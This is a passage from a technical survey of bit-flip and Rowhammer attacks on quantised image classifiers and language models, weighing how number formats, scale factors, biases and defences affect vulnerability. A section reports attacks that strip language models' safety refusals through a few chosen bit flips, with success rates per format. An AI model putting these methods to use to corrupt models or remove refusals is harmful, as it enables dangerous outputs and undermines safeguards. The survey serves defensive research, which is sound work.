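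The layer then converts its sums back to 8-bit codes and clips any that are out of range. Suppose the sums normally lie between −10 and 10, with clipping at 10. Flipping any of the top 13 bits of the bias moves every sum in the channel by at least 32. This either pushes them all to the maximum or makes them all negative, in which case ReLU sets them to zero. An image network adds the same bias at every position in every picture, so the channel's output becomes constant and carries no information. A flipped weight, by contrast, has no effect when its input is zero.

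A normalisation weight also affects its channel on every input, and it has exponent bits because it is stored as a floating-point number. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN. *SBFA* (2025), which describes an attack that breaks language models with one chosen flip, points out that such invalid values cause runtime errors that reveal the attack.

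A flip in a scale factor multiplies every weight in its group by the same number. The example layer's scale factor, 0.0039, is about 1.008 × 2⁻⁸. If it is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its lowest exponent bit halves every weight in the layer, flipping the fourth-lowest multiplies every weight by 256, and flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of every weight. A flip in a weight code still moves the code by at most 128 steps, but that limit does not bound the change in the weight's value if an attacker can change the size of a step. Binary layers have the same weakness, because flipping the sign bit of the shared magnitude has the same effect as flipping every weight in the layer.

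Models can also be sensitive to much smaller changes in their scale factors. *Jumping through Local Minima* (2023) reports that slight adjustments changed the accuracy of 4-bit vision transformers enough to gain 0.5 to 0.8%. (Vision transformers are image classifiers built like language models.)

### Flipping random bits in the right tensors

Earlier researchers, including Hong and colleagues, had set biases aside as too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. Abumandour and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need to hit a particular bit, because so many of the bits in these tensors are harmful when flipped. Their attack, CoarseHammer, identifies the high-precision tensors by their number format and size, then accepts a flip at any bit in them. It uses no weight values, gradients or data.

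To find where the damage comes from, they first flipped one random bit at a time in six convolutional networks and recorded the squared change in the logits, the scores from which a classifier picks its answer. They averaged this over 200 trials for each tensor. The average for the median bias tensor was 65 to 12,000 times that for the median 8-bit weight tensor. Because these averages are of squared changes, the typical change in the scores was about 8 to 110 times as large. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor changed 54% of the network's internal signals by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. The median flip in a quantised tensor changed 1% of the signals by that much and did not lower accuracy.

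Abumandour and colleagues then attacked ten models, assuming at first that every intended flip would succeed. Five of the six convolutional networks classify images, and the sixth recognises spoken commands. The four language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-4-Mini, scored between 56.5% and 63.3% on MMLU before the attack. The attack flipped bits in the 32-bit integer tensors of the convolutional networks and in normalisation tensors and attention-layer biases of the language models.

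In a baseline test, up to 64 flips spread at random over all the parameter bits left median accuracy almost unchanged in five of the six convolutional networks. The exception was the speech network, which keeps 9.7% of its bits in high-precision tensors and fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. When the random flips were confined to high-precision tensors, the convolutional networks fell to chance in at least 89.8% of runs within 32 flips, and the language models in at least 81.5% of runs within 64. In the runs that reached chance, the hardest convolutional network to break, ResNet-50, took a median of 14 flips, and the hardest language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took 24.

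The language-model figures are roughly what one would expect if only flips in the top exponent bit caused a collapse. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so 64 random flips would hit at least one in 87% of runs. If this explanation is right, many of the collapses involved enormous or invalid numbers, which an operator could easily detect. The experiment measured only whether accuracy fell to chance, so it does not show that an attacker could do lasting harm unnoticed.

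An attacker gains more from knowing which tensors to hit than from knowing the weights. Under the same assumption that every flip succeeds, progressive bit search needed 6 to 19 chosen flips in the weights to reduce four of the convolutional networks to chance accuracy, while CoarseHammer needed a median of 2 to 4 random flips on the same networks. Published flip counts for 8-bit models therefore overstate how many flips an attacker needs, because the search behind them left out the most vulnerable tensors.

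Fine-tuning the weights does not remove the weakness either. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six convolutional networks for 50 passes over the data and flipped up to four bits before each pass. Accuracy still fell to chance in every run on four of the networks. The other two partly recovered between flips, but ResNet-18 ended at an average accuracy of 16.4% and ResNet-50 at 24.6%.

They also ran the attack on a desktop computer, using Rowhammer from a program without special privileges. With 16 memory pages known to contain weak cells, the median accuracy of all four language models fell to chance after about 65 flips. Of the five convolutional networks in this test, four ended at or near chance and ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

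### Fewer bits per weight, and clipped signals

If limiting the range of weights protected the whole model, cutting weights from 8 bits to 4 should make the attack less effective. The table gives the share of runs in which CoarseHammer reduced a model's performance to chance or below.

| Model | Weight precision | Accuracy before attack | Runs that reached chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 6-bit | 80.0% | 98.1% |
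| ResNet-8 | 4-bit | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6-bit | 82.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 81.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mainly 6-bit | 63% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mainly 4-bit | 62% | 96% |

Precision made almost no difference, because the biases and normalisation weights stayed in their old formats.

He and colleagues reported that binarising ResNet-20 produced a 19.3-fold increase in the number of bit flips an attack needed. Abumandour and colleagues, who did not attack a binary network themselves, give the counts as 28 and 541. They also point out that binarisation leaves the high-precision tensors alone because binarising them too would greatly reduce accuracy. If the activations are also binary, a damaged bias can only fix a channel at +1 or −1, so each flip may do less harm. Until someone tests attacks on these tensors in a binary network, the 541 flips show only how well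 the binary weights resist attack.

Clipping the signals between layers did little to protect 8-bit networks, although Hong and colleagues had found it very effective in floating-point networks, where the damage comes from huge numbers. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that clips each layer's signals at the largest value seen on a sample of training data, and the attack succeeded just as often on all six convolutional networks. An 8-bit network already clips its signals, and in 91% of layers Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. Ranger leaves a channel wrongly stuck at its maximum unchanged because that value is within the limits. Stricter limits, set separately for each channel and applied after every operation, lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate remained at 96.8% or more on the other five networks.

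### Attacks on scale factors

The direct evidence on scale factors comes from vision transformers. In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in five transformer designs at two levels of quantisation, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method, Flip-S, searches for the scale-factor bits that most help the attack when flipped. It also keeps the flips at least 4 KB apart, because Rowhammer can't reliably produce several chosen flips closer together than that.

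With 50 flips, Flip-S made every model assign more than 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. It matched or beat the best earlier attack with 8 to 20 times fewer flips. That reduction is about as large as the protection that binary weights usually provide, estimated earlier at 3 to 30 times. The networks and attacks differ, so the two factors don't cancel exactly, but a defence that multiplies the number of weight flips needed loses much of its value if the attacker can flip bits in the scale factors instead.

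Language models also provide indirect evidence. In the baseline test of Abumandour and colleagues, up to 64 random flips across all parameter bits reduced the models to chance in as many as 12.5% of runs. Normalisation weights and biases can't explain most of these failures, because they make up less than 0.04% of the bits, and 64 random flips would hit one of them in at most 2.5% of runs.

The weight codes are an unlikely cause too. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped 0.03% of the bits in the 8-bit weight codes of four language models and left everything else intact. This meant more than 15 million flips per trial in each of the two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, compared with about 5 for an undamaged Llama-2-7B. In 1,000 trials per model, three models failed in 0.1%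 or 0.2% of trials and Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4%. This is good evidence for the tolerance claim as it applies to weight codes.

Sixty-four flips are unlikely to do more harm than 15 million unless some of them hit something other than codes. The most likely targets are scale factors, because common language-model formats store one next to each block of weights. With a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, scale factors take up 5.9% of an 8-bit model's weight storage, so about four of 64 random flips would hit one. This remains an inference, because the two studies used different models and different tests of failure. Repeating the baseline with codes and scale factors attacked separately would settle the question.

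Small blocks limit how far a flipped code can move a weight, but they add scale factors that a random flip can hit. In a 4-bit model with the same blocks, scale factors take up 11% of the weight storage. However, each one controls only 32 weights, so a flip that halves or doubles it does much less harm than the same flip in a scale factor for a whole layer.

### Can a small amount of protection fix this?

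In language models, the normalisation weights and biases appear small enough to protect thoroughly. The tensors that Abumandour and colleagues attacked filled at most 289 memory pages on average, or about 1.2 MB, in models that take up billions of bytes. An operator could keep three copies, using another 2.4 MB, and take a majority vote on every bit. A language model already reads nearly all its weights for each word it writes, so reading the extra copies would increase the amount of data read by less than 0.1%.

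Checking all of a model's weights takes longer. Liu and Chen measured this with their own graphics-processor version of RADAR, a defence that stores a short checksum for each group of weights. It added less than 5% to the time needed to read a prompt, but it more than doubled the time per generated token on the two largest of the four models. Two coordinated flips could also evade it, because the second can cancel the first one's effect on the checksum. An operator could use a much stronger check on 1.2 MB of data, or compare it bit by bit with a clean copy.

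Scale factors are harder to protect this way. Copying them takes little memory when there is one per output channel, but when there is one for every 32 weights, keeping three copies of each would increase the size of an 8-bit model by about 12% and of a 4-bit model by about 22%. A range check would take less memory. No scale factor should be negative or hundreds of times larger than its neighbours, so software could reject any that is. This would catch the most extreme flips, but one that only doubled or halved a scale factor would often pass.

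Neither Abumandour and colleagues nor Liu and Chen tested redundant copies or dedicated checks for these tensors, so the argument for them comes from counting the flips an attacker would need. With three copies, the attacker would have to change the same bit in two of them, and CoarseHammer would lose its main advantage, that almost any flip in the right place works. How much harder this would be on a real machine depends on the memory chip and where the copies are stored.

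Existing defences mostly leave these parameters unprotected. Abumandour and colleagues list several that protect only weights, including an error-correction scheme that does not cover 32-bit biases and a weight-reconstruction method whose designers assumed that biases were too small to target. They also argue that ObfusBFA, which moves weights around in memory, relies on misdirected flips doing little harm, which is false if the flips land in a bias tensor. They base these criticisms on the defences' designs and did not attack the defences. Liu and Chen write that existing protection remains insufficient against scale-factor attacks, but they cite Flip-S for this and did not test such an attack themselves.

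Abumandour and colleagues tried one detection method, DeepDyve, and it detected the damage. DeepDyve runs a smaller checker model beside the main one and repeats the calculation whenever their outputs differ. After 20 flips in each model, it flagged more than 96% of inputs. Repeating the calculation didn't correct the errors because the damaged bias was still in memory, but an operator could treat a sudden surge in mismatches as a signal to reload the model.

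Some hardware may avoid this weakness by keeping small tensors in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot flip their bits. T-BFA assumed this arrangement. Abumandour and colleagues exclude such hardware from their claims. However, they note that other researchers have caused faults in on-chip memory by using lasers or, on shared programmable chips, another user's circuit.

### What perfect protection would leave exposed

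If an operator could make every high-precision tensor impossible to alter, an attacker would have to flip weight codes, and the limits on their values would apply in full. Random flips would usually do little harm, but deliberately chosen flips would still work. Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, allowing flips only in the 8-bit weight codes of the main layers. Perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips in every undefended model.

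Robot-control experiments support this. Gao and colleagues did not let the attacker change the scale factors, yet flipping three weight bits chosen by gradient still changed OpenVLA-OFT's movements by about their full range. Flipping 100 bits chosen by the size of the weights had almost no effect, so an attacker who cannot change the small tensors needs a good method for finding which weight bits to flip.

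Liu and Chen's own defence leaves some parameters uncovered and adds data that also needs protection. It mixes each layer's incoming signals so that no single weight receives a very large one, and transforms the weights to match. The method can't cover normalisation weights, because multiplying each channel by its own number and then mixing gives a different result from mixing first and then multiplying. Liu and Chen say that these parameters need a separate mechanism. To mix the signals whenever the model runs, the defence also stores an ordering, a set of signs and a set of mixing depths for every protected layer. These tables add between 0.1% and 0.6% to the model's storage. Liu and Chen assume that an attacker can't alter them, as earlier researchers did for biases and scale factors.

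## Attacks on quantised language models

Flipping a few chosen bits can make a language model give wrong answers or write gibberish. It can also leave the model's abilities intact but undo the training that makes it refuse requests for dangerous help. Users will often notice a loss of ability, but a model that has lost its refusals still seems normal in ordinary use. Chosen flips destroy the abilities of 8-bit models almost as easily as those of 16-bit models. Removing an 8-bit model's refusals seems to take several times as many flips as removing a 16-bit model's, though the evidence comes mainly from one small study.

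### Loss of ability

Liu and Chen needed 2 to 18 flips to break 8-bit language models with progressive bit search, a method from image classification. Other researchers have built searches specifically for language models. *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes GenBFA, which improves sets of bits over many generations in imitation of natural selection. *SBFA* looks for a single bit whose flip breaks the model. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) try to make a model give wrong answers in fluent language. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) change a model's answers to two particular questions and try to leave everything else unchanged.

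The table shows some of their results. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems. "Codes only" means that the attacker could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights, and "any parameter" means that the attacker could also flip bits in the parameters left in 16 bits.

| Source | Model | Weight format | Flips | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8-bit | 3 | MMLU | 67.3% | 0% |
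| *SBFA* | Qwen3-14B | bfloat16 | 1 | MMLU | 77% | 0% |
| *SBFA* | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit, codes only | 1 | MMLU | 79% | 8% |
| *SBFA* | Gemma-3-12B | 8-bit, codes only | 5 | MMLU | 64% | 4% |
| *SBFA* | Gemma-3-12B | 8-bit, any parameter | 1 | MMLU | 73% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit | 50 | GSM8K | 65.7% | 7.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit floating point | 100 | GSM8K | 63.4% | 4.2% |
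| Xu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 8-bit | 50 | GSM8K | 94.7% | 9.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 4-bit floating point | 100 | GSM8K | 93.3% | 9.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8-bit | 4 | GSM8K | not given | 81% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit | 13 | GSM8K | not given | 65% |

The flip counts are not directly comparable because the attacks have different aims. Xu and colleagues fixed their budget of fifty flips in advance, and the attacks in the last two rows are meant to leave the model working.

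### A single fatal bit

*SBFA* tests seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. The search scores each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change one flip can make to it, then tries the 100 highest-scoring flips. It rejects any flip that would take a weight outside the range of values already present in its layer. In bfloat16, a single flip pushed every model below chance on both tests.

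That range rule matters to the case for quantisation because it keeps enormous weights out of the bfloat16 models, as integer codes would. The limit is somewhat looser than in an 8-bit model with a separate scale factor for each channel, because it depends on the largest weight in the whole layer. Even so, a single flip that leaves a weight within its normal range can ruin these models.

For the 8-bit versions, *SBFA* compares an attacker who can flip bits only in the 8-bit weights with one who can also flip bits in the parameters that stay in 16 bits, such as normalisation weights. With every parameter exposed, one flip pushed accuracy below the level of guessing in all 14 cases (seven models on two tests). An attacker limited to the 8-bit weights could do the same with one flip in 11 cases, but needed three for Qwen3-4B on SST-2, and five on MMLU and seven on SST-2 for Gemma-3-12B.

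The formats differ more in how many fatal bits they contain. On MMLU, the search found 8 to 53 bits in each bfloat16 model that were fatal when flipped alone. When restricted to 8-bit weights, it found two in each of six models and none in Gemma. The pattern was weaker on SST-2, where the 8-bit weights of the smallest model still contained 31. These counts are minimums because the search tried only 100 candidates each time.

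The difference doesn't hinder an attacker who can flip any bit, since he needs only one fatal bit, but it does hinder a Rowhammer attacker, who has to get a fatal bit into a weak memory cell. That is much harder with two fatal bits to choose from than with fifty. Storing weights in 8 bits therefore gives some protection that the flip count doesn't reflect. Part of this protection disappears when the attacker can also reach the 16-bit parameters. The number of fatal bits on MMLU then rose from 2 to 62 in Qwen3-1.7B and from none to 22 in Gemma, though it stayed at 8 or below in the other five models. CoarseHammer exploits the same parameters with random flips.

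*SBFA* reports the best of three runs, each scored on 100 test questions. The scores are noisy, since the same undamaged 8-bit Gemma got 64% in one experiment and 73% in another, but noise of that size can't explain a fall to zero. Scores near zero, well below what guessing would give, suggest that the damaged models no longer produced answers in the required form, which an operator would quickly notice. In a bfloat16 Qwen3-8B, a flip chosen using MMLU also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 62% to zero, but on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell only from 83% to 41%. The usual software for ARC-Easy compares the probabilities of the listed options, so a model can score there without writing anything sensible.

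Fatal bits tend to cluster. In Llama-3.1-8B, many lay in one block of weights near the start of the model. When the search skipped that block, it still found 18 fatal bits, most in the corresponding block of the neighbouring layer. Protecting only the block where fatal bits are densest would therefore not make the model safe.

### Fluent wrong answers

The GenBFA attack makes a model produce gibberish. Das and colleagues report that three bit flips in an 8-bit Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity by a factor of 100,000. Xu and colleagues aimed for damage that is harder to notice. Their search looks for bit flips that lower the probability of the content words in the model's original answers, and it penalises flips that make the text as a whole less natural.

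They attacked five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, DROP (questions about a passage of text) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Fifty flips in the 8-bit QwQ-32B lowered its score from 70.3% to 1.7% on DROP and from 78.5% to 6.2% on TriviaQA. After the attacks, every model in both formats scored 12.6% or less on all three tests.

The damage from *SilentStriker* is easier to notice than the attack's name suggests. Xu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rate how natural the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 8-bit models' average ratings ranged from 66 to 91 before the attack and from 52 to 76 after it. The rating instructions were lenient, allowing 60 to 80 points for awkward or even meaningless text. One damaged model named Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain, which could pass for an ordinary mistake, but when asked for the boiling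 point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer.

The 4-bit models used a floating-point format. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy collapsed after about 20 bit flips in the 8-bit model and about 40 in the 4-bit model. The search flipped ten bits at a time, so these figures are coarse, but they suggest that the 4-bit format was harder to attack.

The same experiments show that a poor search can easily make a format look safe. In the 8-bit models, Xu and colleagues always flipped the top bit, which changes an integer code most. In the 4-bit format, the top bit holds only the sign, and flipping it turns a zero into minus zero, which has the same value. When they applied the 8-bit rule to the 4-bit model, 500 flips had no noticeable effect, but 40 were enough for the attack to succeed once they chose the bit that changed each weight most.

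### Changing the answer to one question

Guo and colleagues made three models give false answers when asked who the first president of the United States was and what the highest mountain is. The 8-bit models took 4, 7 and 13 flips, and the bfloat16 versions took 3, 7 and 14. Precision seems to make little or no difference here, but the attacked weights may have been 16-bit in both versions. The main experiments flipped bits only in the output layer, which turns the model's final signals into a score for every possible next word. Guo and colleagues do not say which format this layer had in their 8-bit models, and the software library they used leaves it in 16 bits by default.

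In a more informative experiment, they protected the output layer of Qwen3-8B and attacked the rest of the model. The attack took 17 flips at 8 bits and 5 in bfloat16. The experiment covered only one model and two target questions, but it suggests that making a precise change takes more flips after quantisation to 8 bits, even though quantisation hardly slows an attacker who only wants to break the model.

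The number of flips also depends on the answer the attacker wants. Forcing a bfloat16 Qwen3-8B to give two plausible wrong answers (a later president and a real mountain in Ecuador) took 4 flips, while forcing it to give two names unrelated to the questions took 32.

Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor or nearly absent, but they don't report accuracy before the attack. Xu and colleagues found that undamaged 8-bit versions of the same three models scored 71% to 75% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. After Guo and colleagues' targeted attack, the models scored 36% to 52%. The two groups may have run the test differently, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a drop of 20 to 40 points would not be minor.

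### Loss of refusals

Removing a model's refusals is called jailbreaking, and people usually attempt it with specially worded requests. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) did it by flipping bits, without changing the requests. They attacked ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all stored in the standard 16-bit format. After 5 to 25 flips, the models complied with 80% to 98% of the harmful requests in a test set, while their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

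Zahran and colleagues then tested whether quantised models resist bit-flip attacks better. Their study is the most direct test of how precision affects resistance in language models, because it applies one attack to the same models in four formats. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4-mini in 16-bit floating point, 8-bit floating point (E4M3), 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. Every quantised version had one scale factor per channel, so differences in block size do not affect the comparison.

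The attack flipped one bit per round for 150 rounds. During these rounds, Zahran and colleagues tested each damaged model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An automated judge labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of replies labelled harmful.

| Model | Format | No flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
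| Llama-3.2-3B | 16-bit floating point | 13.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit floating point | 14.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit integer | 17.6% | 51.6% | 71.1% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit integer | 16.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16-bit floating point | 4.4% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8-bit floating point | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
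| Llama-3-8B | 8-bit integer | 5.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4-bit integer | 6.3% | 41.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16-bit floating point | 5.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8-bit floating point | 5.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 8-bit integer | 5.7% | 32.1% | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4-bit integer | 8.2% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

Models in eight-bit floating point resisted the attack best. After 25 flips, each of the three models in this format complied with at most about a sixth of the requests. Llama-3-8B was no more compliant after 150 flips than before the attack. The attack eventually succeeded on the other two, and Phi-4-mini's compliance rate slightly exceeded the 65% limit that the paper's summary states for this format.

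Quantising the weights to eight-bit integers delayed the attack but did not stop it. After 25 flips, all three models were clearly less compliant than their 16-bit versions, but after 150 flips their compliance had risen to between 74% and 86%.

Storing weights as four-bit integers gave little or no protection. In Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, the attack's success rate after 25 bit flips was already above 80%, close to the 16-bit level. Llama-3-8B was more resistant at 25 flips, with a success rate of 41.5% compared with 79.2% at 16 bits, but the difference had almost disappeared by 50 flips.

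Zahran and colleagues also recorded how many flips it took for at least one of three automated judges to label 70% or more of the replies harmful. These counts give a rough multiplier for each format.

| Model | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit integer | 8-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 32 | 14 | not reached |
| Llama-3-8B | 13 | 56 | 13 | not reached |
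| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 41 | 7 | 147 |

By this measure, 8-bit integers raised the number of flips needed about fourfold in every model, while 4-bit integers multiplied it by between 0.6 and 1.6. The 8-bit results support the claim that quantisation makes this kind of attack take more effort, but not the claim that it prevents the attack. An attacker who can flip 56 chosen bits still succeeds against all three 8-bit integer models.

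### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three models are a small sample, and the outcome of each attack depends on the examples that guide its search. Zahran and colleagues guided theirs with 32 harmful requests and sample answers. When they swapped in other sets of 32, the best result within 25 flips varied by 8.2 percentage points for the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B and by 20.1 for Phi-4-mini. The larger gaps in the table, such as those between 8-bit floating point and 16-bit, far exceed this variation, but smaller ones, such as those between 4-bit integers and 16-bit, may not. Of the set sizes they tried, 64 examples always gave the highest final success rate, so an attacker with more time could probably improve on the published figures.

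The judges disagreed widely. After 13 flips in the 4-bit Llama-3-8B, one judge labelled 35.2% of the replies harmful, another 52.2% and the third 73.0%. The third judge also labelled 59.7% of the replies from an unattacked 8-bit floating-point Llama-3-8B as harmful, while the other two labelled less than 4% as harmful. The main results use a single judge throughout, so the disagreement affects the absolute rates more than the ranking of formats. The flip counts in the second table are less reliable because they are based on whichever judge reached 70% first.

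It is also unclear how many of these models were jailbroken and how many had just lost the ability to give coherent answers. Zahran and colleagues do not report general ability after the flips, and their search does nothing to preserve it. Coalson and colleagues used the same main judge and noticed that it often labelled nonsensical repetition as harmful, probably because such replies contain no refusal. If 4-bit models start repeating nonsense more readily than 8-bit ones, their high attack success rates would partly reflect lost ability.

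The largest doubt concerns 8-bit floating point (E4M3), the format with the best results. Zahran and colleagues used the same search method for all four formats, but it picks candidate weights by gradient alone, which suits integer codes better. Suppose the weights in a channel follow a bell curve and the largest lies four standard deviations from zero. In either integer format, flipping the top bit moves any weight by about the size of the largest one. In E4M3, only a sign flip can move a weight that far, and only if the weight is at least half as large as the largest, as about 5% are. The search therefore probably picked mostly weights that it could not move far.

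This may mean that E4M3 is harder to attack because it offers fewer powerful flips, or that the search missed the most damaging ones. *SBFA* introduced a ranking that accounts for how far each weight can move. Guo and colleagues tested it on bfloat16 models and found that a search by gradient alone, under the same limits on range, needed about two to three times as many flips for the same result. Zahran and colleagues also tried changing a whole weight at a time, and this attack failed on the E4M3 version of Llama-3-8B too. It also picked its weights by gradient, however, so it does not settle the question. Xu and colleagues went from 500 harmless flips to 40 fatal ones by adapting their search to the format, so the E4M3 results are promising but weak evidence of protection.

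### Why fewer bits did not mean more protection

The 4-bit integers did much worse than the 8-bit ones, though they should have done better if limiting the set of possible values were what protected a model. As calculated earlier, flipping the top bit moves a 4-bit weight 13% further than an 8-bit one when both share the same largest weight. This explains why 4-bit integers gave no extra protection, but it can hardly account for a two- to sixfold difference in the number of flips.

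No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are conjecture. Rounding to 4 bits may already have weakened the refusals. Developers usually add refusals late in training through small weight adjustments, which coarse rounding could distort. Compliance rates before the attack give this only faint support, since the 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-4-mini complied slightly more often than the 8-bit versions, but the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied slightly less often. These rates don't rule the explanation out, because a model can move closer to complying without showing it in its replies.

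The search may have worked better on 4-bit codes. It allowed 100 trial flips per layer in each round and could try several bits of one weight before moving to the next. An 8-bit weight can use up more of those trials than a 4-bit weight, so the search may have examined fewer weights in the 8-bit models. The locations of the flips are consistent with this explanation. In the 16-bit and 4-bit integer models, the flips were spread over many layers and fell mostly in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words. In both 8-bit formats, they were concentrated in a few layers and fell more often in the blocks that process each word separately. The search may have been stuck in a part of the 8-bit models where flips do less damage. If so, a better search would reduce these models' advantage.

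In the study by Xu and colleagues, 4-bit models seemed to resist attack better than 8-bit ones, the opposite of the result for refusals. Block size could explain the difference. The software Xu and colleagues used normally gives each block of 64 weights in a 4-bit model its own scale factor, which keeps a flipped weight within the range of its block. Zahran and colleagues used one scale factor for a whole channel, which typically contains thousands of weights. The two studies also differ in the type of 4-bit code, the aim of the attack and the search method, so block size is only one possible explanation.

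It is also unclear why 8-bit integers delay the loss of refusals but barely delay the loss of ability. One plausible reason is that any large disturbance in a sensitive place will ruin a model, while removing its refusals takes a specific change in behaviour. Bit flips in integer weights offer a coarse choice of large changes, so an attacker may need several to approximate the intended effect. In floating point, flips in the exponent, sign and fraction can change a weight by many different amounts. This explanation fits the experiment in which Guo and colleagues protected the output layer, where a precise change took 17 flips at 8 bits and 5 in bfloat16.

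### Whether larger models resist better

The experiments give little evidence that a flip matters less in a larger model, even though the computation is spread over more weights. Fifty flips were enough to make both QwQ-32B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse. *SBFA* reports 53, 15, 38 and 40 fatal bits on MMLU for the bfloat16 versions of Qwen3, in order of size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues found no conclusive relation between model size and attack success in 16-bit models of up to 70 billion parameters. Training seemed to matter slightly more. Models given only the simplest kind of safety training lost their refusals after 5 to 20 flips, and the others after 13 to 25.

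The only hint that larger models better resist bit-flip attacks comes from the study by Zahran and colleagues. Of the three models tested, the largest, Llama-3-8B, took the most flips to break at 8-bit integer precision and was the only one that the attack never broke in 8-bit floating point. It was also trained differently from the other two, so this comparison can't show whether size was the reason.

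The search also remains practical in larger models. On a single graphics processor, *SBFA* took about 12 minutes to find one fatal bit in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 18 minutes in one with 14 billion. The method skips nearly all the weights, because a quickly calculated upper limit on their effect shows that they can't be among the top 100.

Xu and colleagues attacked only models that use every weight for every word. Many newer large models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each word. Xu and colleagues point out that software may move idle experts in and out of memory, which would make it harder for a Rowhammer attacker to find a chosen weight and keep it damaged.

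## Binary weights and value limits in models that must stay generally useful

None of the language models attacked in the experiments so far had binary weights, the format that most increased the number of flips needed to attack image classifiers. The classifier results don't carry over directly, because RA-BNN and the other binary classifiers were trained for one task, so one accuracy figure can measure how much performance they lost to binarisation. A language model has to do arithmetic, write programs, recall facts, follow instructions and refuse some requests. A defence may barely affect one of these abilities and badly weaken another, so the ability a model keeps across tasks matters as much as the number of flips an attacker needs. It also matters whether anyone has attacked the defence knowing how it works.

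Retraining a language model also takes far more computation than retraining a small classifier. BitNet b1.58 2B-4T, a Microsoft language model with very low-precision weights, has about 2 billion weights and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 5 × 10²² operations. Training a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 dataset takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 20 million times fewer. The owner of a small classifier can retrain it with binary weights in an afternoon, but few owners of a language model could afford to retrain theirs.

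### Converting a finished model

Rounding a trained model's weights takes little compute, but it gets much harder below 4 bits. The table shows why. It gives the typical error in a neuron's sum as a share of the sum's typical size, assuming that a layer's weights follow a bell curve, that the largest lies four standard deviations from zero, and that rounding errors in different weights are unrelated.

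| Format | Typical error in the sum |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 0.9% |
| 4-bit integer | 16% |
| Ternary | 51% |
| Binary | 60% |

These figures assume plain rounding with one scale factor for the layer. Giving smaller blocks of weights their own scale factors reduces the error at 4 bits, and better methods adjust the weights to compensate for it. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026), which converts a finished 4-billion-parameter model to ternary weights, describes several methods developed for higher precisions than ternary, including GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ estimates how errors in different weights combine and chooses rounded values that reduce the error in the layer's output. AWQ uses the model's signals to identify the most important weights and protects them.

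Even at 4 bits, the loss can be uneven. In the experiments described earlier, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths by 2.3 percentage points, but lowered the success rate of the robot-control model OpenVLA by 12 points. Ternary and binary rounding start from an error three to four times as large. An operator who wanted binary weights for protection would have to measure the loss on every task the model is meant to do, because a small loss on one task is weak evidence of a small loss on others.

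### Training with few-valued weights from the start

The other route is to train the model with low-precision weights, as binarisation-aware training does for classifiers. BitNet, introduced in 2023, applied this approach to language models using binary weights, and BitNet b1.58 used ternary weights instead. The 1.58 is approximately log₂ 3, the minimum average number of bits needed to store one of three values.

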